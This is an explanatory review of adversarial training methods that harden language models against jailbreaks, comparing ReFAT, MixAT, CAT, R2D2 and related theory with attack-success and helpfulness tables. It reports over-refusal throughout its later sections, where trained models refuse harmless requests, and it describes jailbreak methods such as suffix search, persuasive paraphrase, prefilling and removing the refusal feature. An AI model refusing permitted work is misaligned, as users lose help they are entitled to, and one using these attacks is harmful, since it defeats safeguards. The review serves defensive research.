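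Their attack adds a shift to the hidden states after layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of each. It changes only the prompt positions, and optimises the four shifts together to make the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely. Training then adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely while the shifts are in place. To keep the model useful, they also trained Llama 2 on ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, they penalised any change in the model's probabilities for replies to harmless prompts.

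The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. AutoPrompt is an older token search. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG suffix.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With embedding and hidden-state attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
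| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Refusal training without any attacks accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. Adding attacks to the training made more difference against PAIR, which had become more successful after refusal training alone. How much the hidden-state attacks contributed is unclear, because the researchers didn't train a Llama 3 model on embedding attacks alone. Training a Llama 2 model that way cut its ASR under GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%, compared with 0.7% for R2D2 on the same model, which leaves little for hidden-state attacks to add against GCG.

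These percentages also depend heavily on which grader is used. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader called StrongReject, which gave GCG a 19.7% success rate against the original Llama 3. With HarmBench's grader, the rate was 59.6%. After reading some of the replies, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the successes StrongReject recorded were false. The methods ranked similarly with both graders, so comparisons within the table are more reliable than comparisons with other studies.

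In one version, the attack only steers the model away from refusing, without targeting a particular harmful reply. Training with this version protected much less well against GCG and prefilling. The trained model also had weaknesses that no automated attack had found. People could still get a harmful answer by presenting the request as a question for a history class.

As with CAT, the saving in compute depends on how it is measured. Their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reduces the compute further by searching for the shifts on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons. So far, the researchers have tested this only on models that classify text, not on models that write answers.

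### Removing the refusal signal

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, removed the search for perturbations. They built on Arditi and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its hidden states. This direction, called the refusal feature, is the difference between the model's average hidden state at the last token of a set of harmful prompts and the same average for a set of harmless ones. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate it.

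Jailbreaks appear to work by suppressing the refusal feature. Yu and colleagues compared hidden states before and after four kinds of successful attack, including GCG, on three models. All four moved the hidden states in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. To test whether this shift caused the jailbreaks, they reran the successful attacks while holding the feature at its average value for the original requests. The attacks then mostly failed.

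If every attack ends up suppressing the same signal, known as the refusal feature, the defender can suppress it directly and train the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT does this for harmful requests about half the time and trains on them normally otherwise. It subtracts the feature from the hidden states in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. Because the weights change during training, ReFAT recalculates the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, which takes a few extra forward passes and no extra backward passes.

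The researchers tested the models on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three graders. The last attack listed for each model removes the refusal feature directly, which requires access to the model's internals.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: GCG | PAIR | Feature removed | Mistral 7B: GCG | PAIR | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
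| Refusal training alone | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

ReFAT did best against PAIR on both models. Against GCG, it did best on Mistral and on Gemma 7B, where the attack success rate fell from 61.4% to 11.6%, but CAT and latent adversarial training beat it on Llama 3. It also did best when the refusal feature was removed, which is unsurprising because ReFAT trains models against that attack.

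Refusal training alone hardly affected GCG here, but it accounted for most of the improvement in the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues. One likely reason is that their refusal training included an away loss, which lowers the probability of the harmful reply, while the refusal training here only taught the model to refuse.

Yu and colleagues say ReFAT needs about 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but their table gives 2,572 passes for R2D2 and 2.5 for ReFAT, a ratio of about 1,030. The 1,700 figure matches the table only if backward passes are excluded.

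Some GCG suffixes still jailbroke the model. They tended to make it answer in Italian or slang, which was very different from the plain English instructions the researchers had used to calculate the feature. The researchers suggest calculating it from more varied prompts.

### MixAT's two kinds of attack

An embedding attack searches only a small region around the original request. A persuasive rewording may lie far outside that region, which would explain why PAIR did so well against some CAT-trained models. *MIXAT* moves the region by first rewriting the harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase and then running CAT's ten-step attack on the paraphrase's embeddings.

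MixAT's paraphrases come from PAP, a method with 40 persuasion strategies, such as claiming a professional reason for asking. A language model writes the paraphrases for less than a dollar per training run. MixAT starts its attack from a paraphrase in about half of its training batches and from the plain request in the others. It uses the same kind of losses as CAT.

The researchers trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and attacked each in seven ways, again using 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives their results for Zephyr 7B. They made two versions for latent adversarial training, and the table shows the more robust one.

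| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | Latent training | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 85% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 85% | 15% | 42.5% | 30% | 0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 85% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 100% | 45% | 5% | 15% | 5% | 2.5% |
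| At least one of these | 100% | 77.5% | 70% | 52.5% | 15% | 7.5% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, yet at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests. CAT did little better by this measure. An attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work, so the at-least-one ASR is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve than the ASR of any single attack. MixAT reduced the at-least-one ASR to 15%, but the model answered only 74% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.8%.

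Applying both attacks to the same prompt seems to matter. After training on paraphrases alone, GCG still had an ASR of 55% and an at-least-one ASR of 77.5%. Alternating between unshifted paraphrases and embedding attacks on plain requests gave 22.5%.

The at-least-one ASR for other models was as follows:

| Model | No defence | CAT | Latent training | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
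| Mistral 7B | 100% | 95% | not tested | 52.5% | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 82.5% | not tested | 12.5% | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | not tested | 7.5% | not tested |

The abstract of *MIXAT* reports an at-least-one ASR below 20%. Llama 3 8B was above that when trained without GCG, and Mistral 7B was far above it, mostly because GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests. The at-least-one ASR of 40% shown for latent training on Llama 3 is for the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, on which GCG never succeeded. When the MixAT researchers trained their own version with the public code, the rate was 67.5%. They found the method hard to tune, so their comparison may not show it at its best.

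MixAT also uses less compute than CAT, because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Training Zephyr 7B with MixAT took four hours on two A100 GPUs. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen took 5 hours 15 minutes on two newer H200s, compared with 11 hours 20 minutes for CAT.

### How stable the results are

With only 40 requests, these figures can vary a good deal by chance. In three attacks on the same CAT-trained Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. The at-least-one ASR, which here excludes the human-written jailbreaks, was 70%, 40% and 55%. For MixAT it was 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, so the gap between the two methods is larger than the variation between runs.

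MixAT also resisted attacks better than CAT in a larger test of 240 requests, which excluded GCG and the human-written jailbreaks. At least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The researchers left out GCG because it would have taken six days per model on an A100.

Results for PAIR are especially hard to compare across studies. Against the R2D2 model, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests here, 48% in tests by Mazeika and colleagues, and 60% in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues. In the MixAT tests on a different set of 40 harmful requests, it succeeded on 87.5%.

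Repeated attempts also help the attacker. The researchers sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt from the MixAT version of Llama 3. At higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random, the average ASR barely changed, but more prompts produced at least one harmful reply among the ten.

### Putting some suffixes back

MixAT was still most vulnerable to GCG, so the researchers made 10% of the training prompts GCG attacks with added embedding shifts and split the rest equally between paraphrases and plain requests. To save time, they ran GCG for 100 search steps in training, compared with 500 in the tests.

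On Zephyr, GCG's ASR fell from 12.5% (five requests) to 2.5% (one), which may be partly due to chance. When the researchers varied the share of paraphrases in ordinary MixAT, GCG's ASR ranged from 2.5% to 15%, and three of those versions reached 2.5% without training on any suffixes. The fall on Llama 3 8B, from 22.5% (nine requests) to 2.5% (one), is more convincing.

The researchers say in one place that adding suffixes takes five times the training time, and in another that it takes eight times the computation. Their timings support the higher figure. Training Zephyr on one H200 took 2 hours 5 minutes without suffixes and 16 hours with them, and the estimated cost rose from about $11 to $80. That is still less than half their estimate for R2D2, and the resulting model has a much lower at-least-one ASR.

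### Attacks made once in advance

The researchers also tested how much MixAT gains from regenerating its attacks as the model changes. In a static version, they generated all the attacks, including the embedding shifts, against the original model before training began. The at-least-one ASR was about twice as high with this version as with standard MixAT. On Zephyr 7B it was 25%, compared with 12.5% for the standard version, and on Llama 3 8B it was 52.5%, compared with 25%.

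Those figures come from the text of *MIXAT*. Its tables give 15% instead of 12.5% for the dynamic version on Zephyr, and 55% instead of 52.5% for the static version on Llama 3. The results tables above use 15% for Zephyr. The 12.5% figure matches a run without the human-written jailbreaks, which probably explains the difference. With either set of figures, the static version's at-least-one ASR was well above the dynamic version's on Zephyr and more than twice as high on Llama 3.

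On Zephyr, the static version did no worse than the dynamic one against GCG (10% ASR, compared with 12.5%), but PAIR's ASR rose from 0% to 20%. On Llama 3, the static version did worse on nearly every measure. GCG's ASR rose from 22.5% to 40% and PAIR's from 2.5% to 30%, and the model answered 12.5% of harmful requests made without any attack, while the dynamic version refused them all. An embedding shift calculated for the original weights probably stops working early in training, and after that the model can learn little from it.

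## Theory of why short or artificial attacks in training can help

Defenders would save a lot of computation if training on short suffixes also protected a model against long ones, or if training on shifted embeddings protected it against text attacks. Experiments suggest that both work to some degree. Fu and colleagues looked for a theoretical explanation for suffix length, and two of them, Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang, did the same for embedding attacks in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. Their theorems are about a one-layer linear transformer that does regression, which is much simpler than an LLM.

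### Regression in a prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (3, 6) and (−2, −4), followed by the number 5. The right answer is 10, because the second number in each pair is twice the first. Another prompt might use a multiplier of 7. The model's weights don't change between prompts, so it has to infer the multiplier from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In the theorems, each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers, and its label *y* is a weighted sum of them. A prompt has *N* labelled examples and a final input *x*_q without a label. Every prompt has its own weights *w*, which play the part of the multiplier. The model has a single attention layer, without the non-linear function that attention normally includes. After training, its answer has a simple form:

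> answer = (average of *y x* over the examples) · *B x*_q

Training sets the matrix *B*. If the numbers in *x* are independent and have variance one, the average of *y x* is close to *w*, so the model's prediction is nearly right when *B* leaves *x*_q unchanged.

Fu and colleagues let an attacker add *M* examples after the original *N*. The attacker can shift each added input by a vector of length at most ε, but can't change the labels. The added examples represent the suffix, *M* represents its length in tokens, and ε represents the limited vocabulary from which a real attacker must choose. The attacker picks the shifts that maximise the squared error of the answer, and adversarial training picks *B* to minimise that worst-case error. The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so the researchers minimise an upper bound on the true loss.

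The shifts distort the average, which the model then multiplies by *B x*_q. A smaller *B* therefore passes on less of the attack, but it also makes every answer too small.

### The square-root result

For a model trained with *M*_train altered examples and attacked with *M*_test, Fu and colleagues prove that:

> error under attack ≤ O(*d*) + O(*d*²/*N*) + O(*N*² × *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴)

O omits constant factors. Only the last term, *N*² times the fourth power of √*M*_test / *M*_train, contains the attack lengths. The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt, and that the attacker can shift an input by roughly its own typical length.

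The training suffix only has to grow with the square root of the attack's length to keep the bound at the same level. Suppose a defender trains on 20-token suffixes and faces 30-token attacks, so the ratio is √30/20, or about 0.27. If attackers quadruple their suffixes to 120 tokens, the defender only has to double the training suffixes to 40, because √120/40 is also about 0.27. If the defender stays at 20 tokens, the ratio doubles and the last term grows sixteenfold.

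This result describes scaling, and it doesn't mean that training on ten-token suffixes is enough against 100-token attacks. For those lengths, with *N* = 100 and *d* = 10 and ignoring the hidden constants, the last term would be 10,000, compared with 10 for the first. Reducing the last term to 10 would take training suffixes of about 56 tokens.

The bound is also loose. A model that always answers zero ignores its prompt, so no attack can affect it. With independent inputs of variance one, its average error (half the squared difference) is *d*/2. The bound in its exact form never falls below 2*d*, four times as much, so it can't show that adversarial training produces anything better than this model.

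In the solution that Fu and colleagues derive, the model resists attacks by relying less on its prompt as the training suffix gets longer. With *d* = 10, *N* = 100 and ε = √10, its answers to clean prompts average about 90% of the right value when training includes no altered examples, 75% with 5, 26% with 20 and 8% with 50.

### Tests on real models

Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Each run used GCG suffixes of one fixed length between 5 and 50 tokens. Each training batch had 8 attacks and 56 ordinary instructions. The researchers attacked the trained models on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten sampled replies was harmful.

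They report that training on 20-token suffixes reduced the ASR by at least 30% in all experiments, including attacks with 120 tokens. They don't say whether they mean percentage points. A fall of 30 points is always a relative fall of at least 30%, so the relative reading is the safe one, but it would allow a fall from 90% to only 63%. For suffix attacks on the five main models, they show the rates before and after training only as curves. They give exact figures for GCG on a larger model, Vicuna 13B, where the improvement was far greater than 30% on either reading:

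| Length of attack suffix (tokens) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained on 5-token suffixes | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| Trained on 20-token suffixes | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

Training on adversarial suffixes of 20 tokens lowered the attack success rate by 80 to 92 percentage points. Training on five-token suffixes was enough to defend against attacks of the same length but not against long ones.

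These figures also allow a rough check of the square root. The ratio √*M*_test / *M*_train is 0.45 both for 5-token attacks on the model trained with 5 tokens and for 80-token attacks on the model trained with 20, and the ASRs were fairly close, at 11% and 6%. If ASR depended on the plain ratio *M*_test / *M*_train, 20-token attacks on the 5-token model should have done about as well as 80-token attacks on the 20-token model, because the ratio is 4 in both cases. They succeeded on 30% of requests, compared with 6%. The square root fits better, although two training lengths are too few to establish the exact power.

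Fu and colleagues calculated the correlation between their ratio and the ASR on the five main models, over 48 combinations of training and attack length. For GCG, it was between 0.76 and 0.93. Almost any formula would produce some of this correlation, because the ratio falls whenever the training suffix gets longer, and longer training suffixes generally protected better. A comparison with rival formulas would have been a stronger test. Some results also showed the opposite trend. On Mistral trained with 30-token suffixes, GCG's ASR fell from 11% to 5% as the attack suffix grew from 5 tokens to 120.

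The pattern was weaker for attacks the models hadn't trained on. For BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token without gradients, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.68 and was not statistically significant on Llama 3. For GCQ, another suffix search, it was about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen but zero on Llama 3. Two other suffix attacks rarely succeeded after training, so there was little variation to explain.

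The theory doesn't cover attacks without a suffix, and training on longer suffixes didn't reliably help against them. PAIR's attack success rate on Vicuna 7B fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. The success rate of DeepInception, a hand-written role-play prompt, fell from 76% to zero after training with 20-token suffixes.

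Training with shorter suffixes saves a useful but moderate amount of computation. Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours to train with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. The other four models took 52% to 58% more time with the longer suffixes.

### The embedding radius

CAT trains on shifted embeddings that nobody could type, so its success against typed suffixes needs a different explanation. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix *W* to the regression model, which converts each input before the attention layer reads it. During training, the attacker shifts every converted example by at most ε. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the last *M* original inputs, by at most ρ each. The theorem therefore asks whether training against one kind of attack limits the damage from the other:

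> error under attack ≤ O( (1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_*d*⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σ's are the singular values of *W*, and σ_min is the smallest. If *W* stays the same, a larger training radius ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. Fu and Wang use this to explain why CAT works. The *M* in the formula should probably be *M*², because the proof seems to include the shift of only one altered example instead of the sum over all *M*, but this doesn't affect the role of ε or the singular values.

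The bound would fall less, or not at all, if training also made the embeddings larger. Doubling both *W* and ε leaves the fraction unchanged, so larger embeddings could offset a larger radius.

### From singular values to ER-CAT

A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that extends 3 units from the centre along one axis and 1 unit along the other. A small change in the input causes a large change in the embedding if it lies in a direction with a large singular value. If the singular value is small, information in that direction has little effect on the embedding, and a slight shift of the embedding can obscure it.

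In the bound, large singular values raise the numerator and a small σ_min lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang concluded that a robust model should have an embedding matrix with neither very large nor very small singular values. Their method, Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training (ER-CAT), adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

> *β* × sum of (σ_i − average σ)²

The weight *β* sets how much the penalty counts. Singular values of 3 and 1 average 2 and give a sum of 2, while two singular values of 2 give a sum of zero. Training with the penalty therefore pulls the singular values towards each other.

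A small example shows how this affects the bound and the model. With *d* = 2, independent inputs of variance one and a long prompt, the trained model keeps a share σ²/(σ² + 2ε²) of the right answer in each direction, according to Fu and Wang's solution. On average, the squared change an attacker can cause in the answer is proportional to the sum of these squared shares, listed in the table as the attacker's influence.

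| Singular values and radius | Fraction in the bound | Shares of the right answer kept | Attacker's influence | Error without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1, ε = 1 | 41 | 82% and 33% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 3 and 1, ε = 2 | 4.8 | 53% and 11% | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 2 and 2, ε = 1 | 1.9 | 67% and 67% | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Doubling the radius weakens the attacker by shrinking the answers, but it also doubles the error on clean prompts. Equalising the singular values cuts the fraction in the bound more than twentyfold, yet the attacker's influence rises slightly. The bound overstates the danger of unequal values because the proof combines the worst case for large singular values with the worst case for small ones. In this example, the penalty makes the model more accurate but no more resistant to the attack.

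The experiments on real models don't test the theorem's main prediction, since Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 throughout. Their comparison of ER-CAT with CAT also doesn't isolate the effect of the added penalty, because they gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight could by itself preserve more helpfulness. When they varied *β* between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, neither robustness nor helpfulness changed in a consistent direction. They suggest that their optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the effect of changing the weight.

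### From regression to refusal

Fu and colleagues describe their result in conference slides as a bound for adversarially trained LLMs, but the theorem covers only the linear regression model. They argue for applying it more widely by pointing to similarities between the two. For example, one can write each token as a list of zeros with a single one, so swapping a token is a shift of fixed length, √2. But a real attacker can only swap one token for another, while the attacker in the theorem can move an input in any direction by up to ε. Chat models also have dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, which could amplify or cancel a small change.

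A larger gap is that the regression model can't refuse to answer. Every prompt has one correct answer, and the attacker only has to make the model miss it, by any amount and in any direction. A jailbreak aims at a particular harmful reply, and the model has to recognise the request as harmful and refuse. The regression problem has no harmful requests, or harmless ones that resemble them, so over-refusal can't occur.

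Even for the regression model, the theorems give only an upper bound on the error. Lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the model with the lower bound may be the easier one to attack. The theorems are a reason to try short suffixes or embedding attacks in training, but developers can't use them to predict the attack success rate.

The bounds are also a poor guide to helpfulness. An attacker can leave the examples unchanged, so the error under attack is at least as large as the error on clean prompts, and an upper bound on the error under attack also applies to the error on clean prompts. But both bounds are higher than the error of a model that always answers zero, so a model could satisfy them and still be useless. Fu and colleagues measured the helpfulness of their chat models separately and found that adversarial training had reduced it.

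## Measurements of lost helpfulness and over-refusal in adversarially trained models

The measured loss of helpfulness depends on the test. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the adversarially trained R2D2 scores 56.1%, almost the same as the 56.2% scored by Zephyr 7B, the ordinary chat model built on the same pretrained base. The loss appears on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests written to provoke needless refusals, where Zephyr answers 98.8% of the requests and R2D2 answers 33.6%.

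These figures come from *MIXAT*, which gives several measures for each model. On MT-Bench, a judge model grades answers to open-ended questions, and the grades are shown here as percentages. The Harmless set has 40 everyday requests, such as one for a chocolate cake recipe, written in the same style as HarmBench's harmful requests.

| Measure | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
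| MMLU | 56.2% | 56.1% | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench | 61.4% | 50.2% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| Harmless set answered | 100% | 30.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| XSTest answered | 98.8% | 33.6% | 50.8% | 74.0% |

CAT does worse than R2D2 on both multiple-choice tests but far better on the Harmless set. CAT and MixAT look equally compliant on the Harmless set, but their XSTest scores differ by 23 points.

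XSTest doesn't predict how often ordinary users would get a refusal. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that refusal rates on XSTest are far above those in normal traffic, and that models without a defence already refused 8% to 10% of its harmless prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines 50 XSTest prompts with 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which is closer to everyday use. But it detects refusals by keyword, so an evasive answer counts as compliance.

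### MMLU and XSTest on six models

The MixAT researchers ran both tests on models from four families. Each cell gives the MMLU score and then the share of XSTest answered.

| Model | No added training | CAT | Latent training | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 56.2% / 98.8% | 54.8% / 50.8% | 22.9% / 38.4% | 55.8% / 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.5% / 99.2% | 52.8% / 68.8% | not tested | 52.8% / 55.2% |
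| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% / 98.0% | 58.0% / 48.4% | 58.3% / 63.6% | 59.1% / 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0% / 94.4% | 61.5% / 73.2% | not tested | 63.4% / 59.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77.7% / 99.2% | 76.5% / 52.4% | 72.7% / 78.8% | 75.6% / 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.1% / 98.8% | 79.7% / 42.0% | not tested | 80.7% / 47.2% |

CAT and MixAT never changed MMLU scores by more than 3 points, but they cut XSTest compliance by at least 21 points on every model and by as much as 59. Larger models did no better. MixAT lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's XSTest compliance from 98.8% to 47.2%, while its MMLU score fell by less than half a point.

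*MIXAT* claims that its method beats others on both robustness and utility and offers the best trade-off between them. The XSTest results support this on Zephyr and the larger Qwen, where MixAT resisted attacks better than CAT and refused less. On the other four models, MixAT had a much lower at-least-one ASR than CAT but refused more.

Latent training on Zephyr shows how severe the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness can be. The more robust of two versions, shown in the table, scored 22.9% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Training for the other version penalised changes in the model's replies to harmless prompts. That version answered 93.2% of XSTest prompts, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests.

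XSTest scores also vary widely by chance between training runs. The researchers trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed, and the three models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest. Their at-least-one ASR was 12.5% each time, and their average score on the multiple-choice tests stayed between 63.8% and 64.4%. Most of the models in the table come from a single training run, so a gap of 10 or 15 points between two methods may be due to chance. The drop from the original models is too large and consistent for chance to explain.

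A developer could use this variation cheaply by training several models and keeping the one that refuses least, since a MixAT run on Zephyr costs about $11. The developer would then need to measure that model on fresh harmless prompts, because the best of several scores on one test exaggerates how good the model is.

Regenerating the attacks during training may also increase refusals. On Llama 3, the dynamic version of MixAT, which does this, answered 40% of XSTest prompts, while the static version answered 56% but was much easier to attack. On Zephyr, the dynamic and static versions answered nearly the same share, at 74.0% and 73.6%.

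### Benchmarks without the chat format

Xhonneux and colleagues traced part of the disagreement between tests to the way researchers run them. A chat model normally receives each message in a fixed format, with markers around the user's turn. Safety tests use this format, but standard runs of MMLU and ARC give the model plain text, even though no real service changes the format depending on whether a request is harmful. A model can therefore refuse most requests in chat and still score well on these benchmarks.

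The scoring also hides refusals. On ARC, the tester counts whichever answer option the model gives the highest probability as its choice, so the tester records an answer even when the model would have begun its reply with "Sorry".

When the MixAT researchers repeated the tests with the chat format, R2D2's MMLU score fell from 56.1% to 47.8%. The original Zephyr's score barely changed, from 56.2% to 55.6%, and the CAT-trained version's rose from 54.8% to 55.2%. In the chat format, which is the one people use, R2D2 scored about 8 points below Zephyr on MMLU instead of a tenth of a point. On ARC-Challenge, the gap grew from about 2 points to 9.

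Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to each model in the chat format and counted refusals by looking for the word "Sorry" in the answers. The original models refused none, R2D2 refused 308 (5.4%) and the CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217 (3.8%). Most of these exam questions have nothing to do with crime or weapons. Refusals alone could lower R2D2's MMLU score by at most 5.4 points, so it probably also answers some questions less accurately in chat.

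### Models that learn the wording of harmful datasets

The second cause is the training data. The requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, another common set, are mostly commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". A model trained to refuse them can learn to refuse the phrasing as well as the content. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked whether it could please tell one. It also answered a request to explain how to build a bomb when they reworded it in the same way.

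They built two small tests around this failure. One is the Harmless set, whose 40 requests use the command style for subjects such as photosynthesis, knitting and changing a tyre. The other rewrites harmful HarmBench requests as polite questions. Their results, with the MMLU refusals alongside, were as follows:

| Model | Training | MMLU without chat format | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless set answered | MMLU questions refused in chat | ASR for polite harmful requests |
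|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none added | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | none added | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 0 | 25% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 20 | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 2 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 0 | 42.5% |
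| Mistral 7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 20 | 15% |
| Zephyr 7B | none added | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 0 | 52.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 217 | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 308 | 12.5% |

R2D2 has the best MMLU score of the three Zephyr models but answers fewer than half of the harmless commands. It answered 12.5% of the polite harmful requests, well below the original Zephyr's 52.5%, so it did learn something about the content of harmful requests. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers found several harmful answers that their automatic grader had marked as safe.

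On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO preserved much more compliance than CAT, and none of the polite requests succeeded. One would expect this result because CAPO's loss has a target that blanket refusal would overshoot. On Gemma, however, the polite requests succeeded more often after CAPO than before it.

The wording of a request and its apparent subject seem to trigger refusals separately. The CAT-trained Zephyr answers nearly all of the Harmless set, so the command style alone doesn't cause refusals. It still refuses half of XSTest, whose prompts mostly sound dangerous. R2D2 over-refuses on both sets. A test with only one kind of prompt would miss one of these problems.

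Some of the MixAT results hint that plain harmful requests in the training data cause much of the over-refusal. The MixAT experiments varied the share of training attacks built on persuasive paraphrases, with the rest built on plain requests. With no plain requests, the model answered 93.6% of XSTest and had an at-least-one ASR of 12.5%. A model trained on paraphrases without embedding shifts answered 94.0% but was easy to attack. Plain requests are short and blunt, like many of XSTest's prompts, while the paraphrases are long and elaborate, so a model that has learned to refuse only elaborate prompts may still answer short ones.

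This is only weak evidence, because each share had one training run and a run with 90% paraphrases answered 53.6%. The model trained without plain requests also complied with 7.5% of harmful requests made without an attack. The three versions with the lowest at-least-one ASRs, between 5% and 10%, answered only 41% to 54% of XSTest.

### CAT and ER-CAT on six chat models

Fu and Wang used a measure that combines refusals and poor answers. They calculated each model's AlpacaEval win rate against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. They adjusted the win rate so that longer answers gain no advantage. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

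The attack success rate was measured on 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. Each jailbreak prompt was sent to the model five times, and the results were averaged. Zhu's AutoDAN is a suffix attack, different from the genetic search of the same name.

| Model | Training | Win rate | PAIR | DeepInception | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | Zhu's AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
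| Vicuna 7B | none added | 76.9% | 64.4% | 39.8% | 84.6% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 14.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | CAT | 36.7% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | ER-CAT | 65.1% | 16.0% | 8.2% | 16.4% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 91.0% | 56.0% | 49.8% | 74.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 43.0% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 15.8% | 12.2% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | ER-CAT | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
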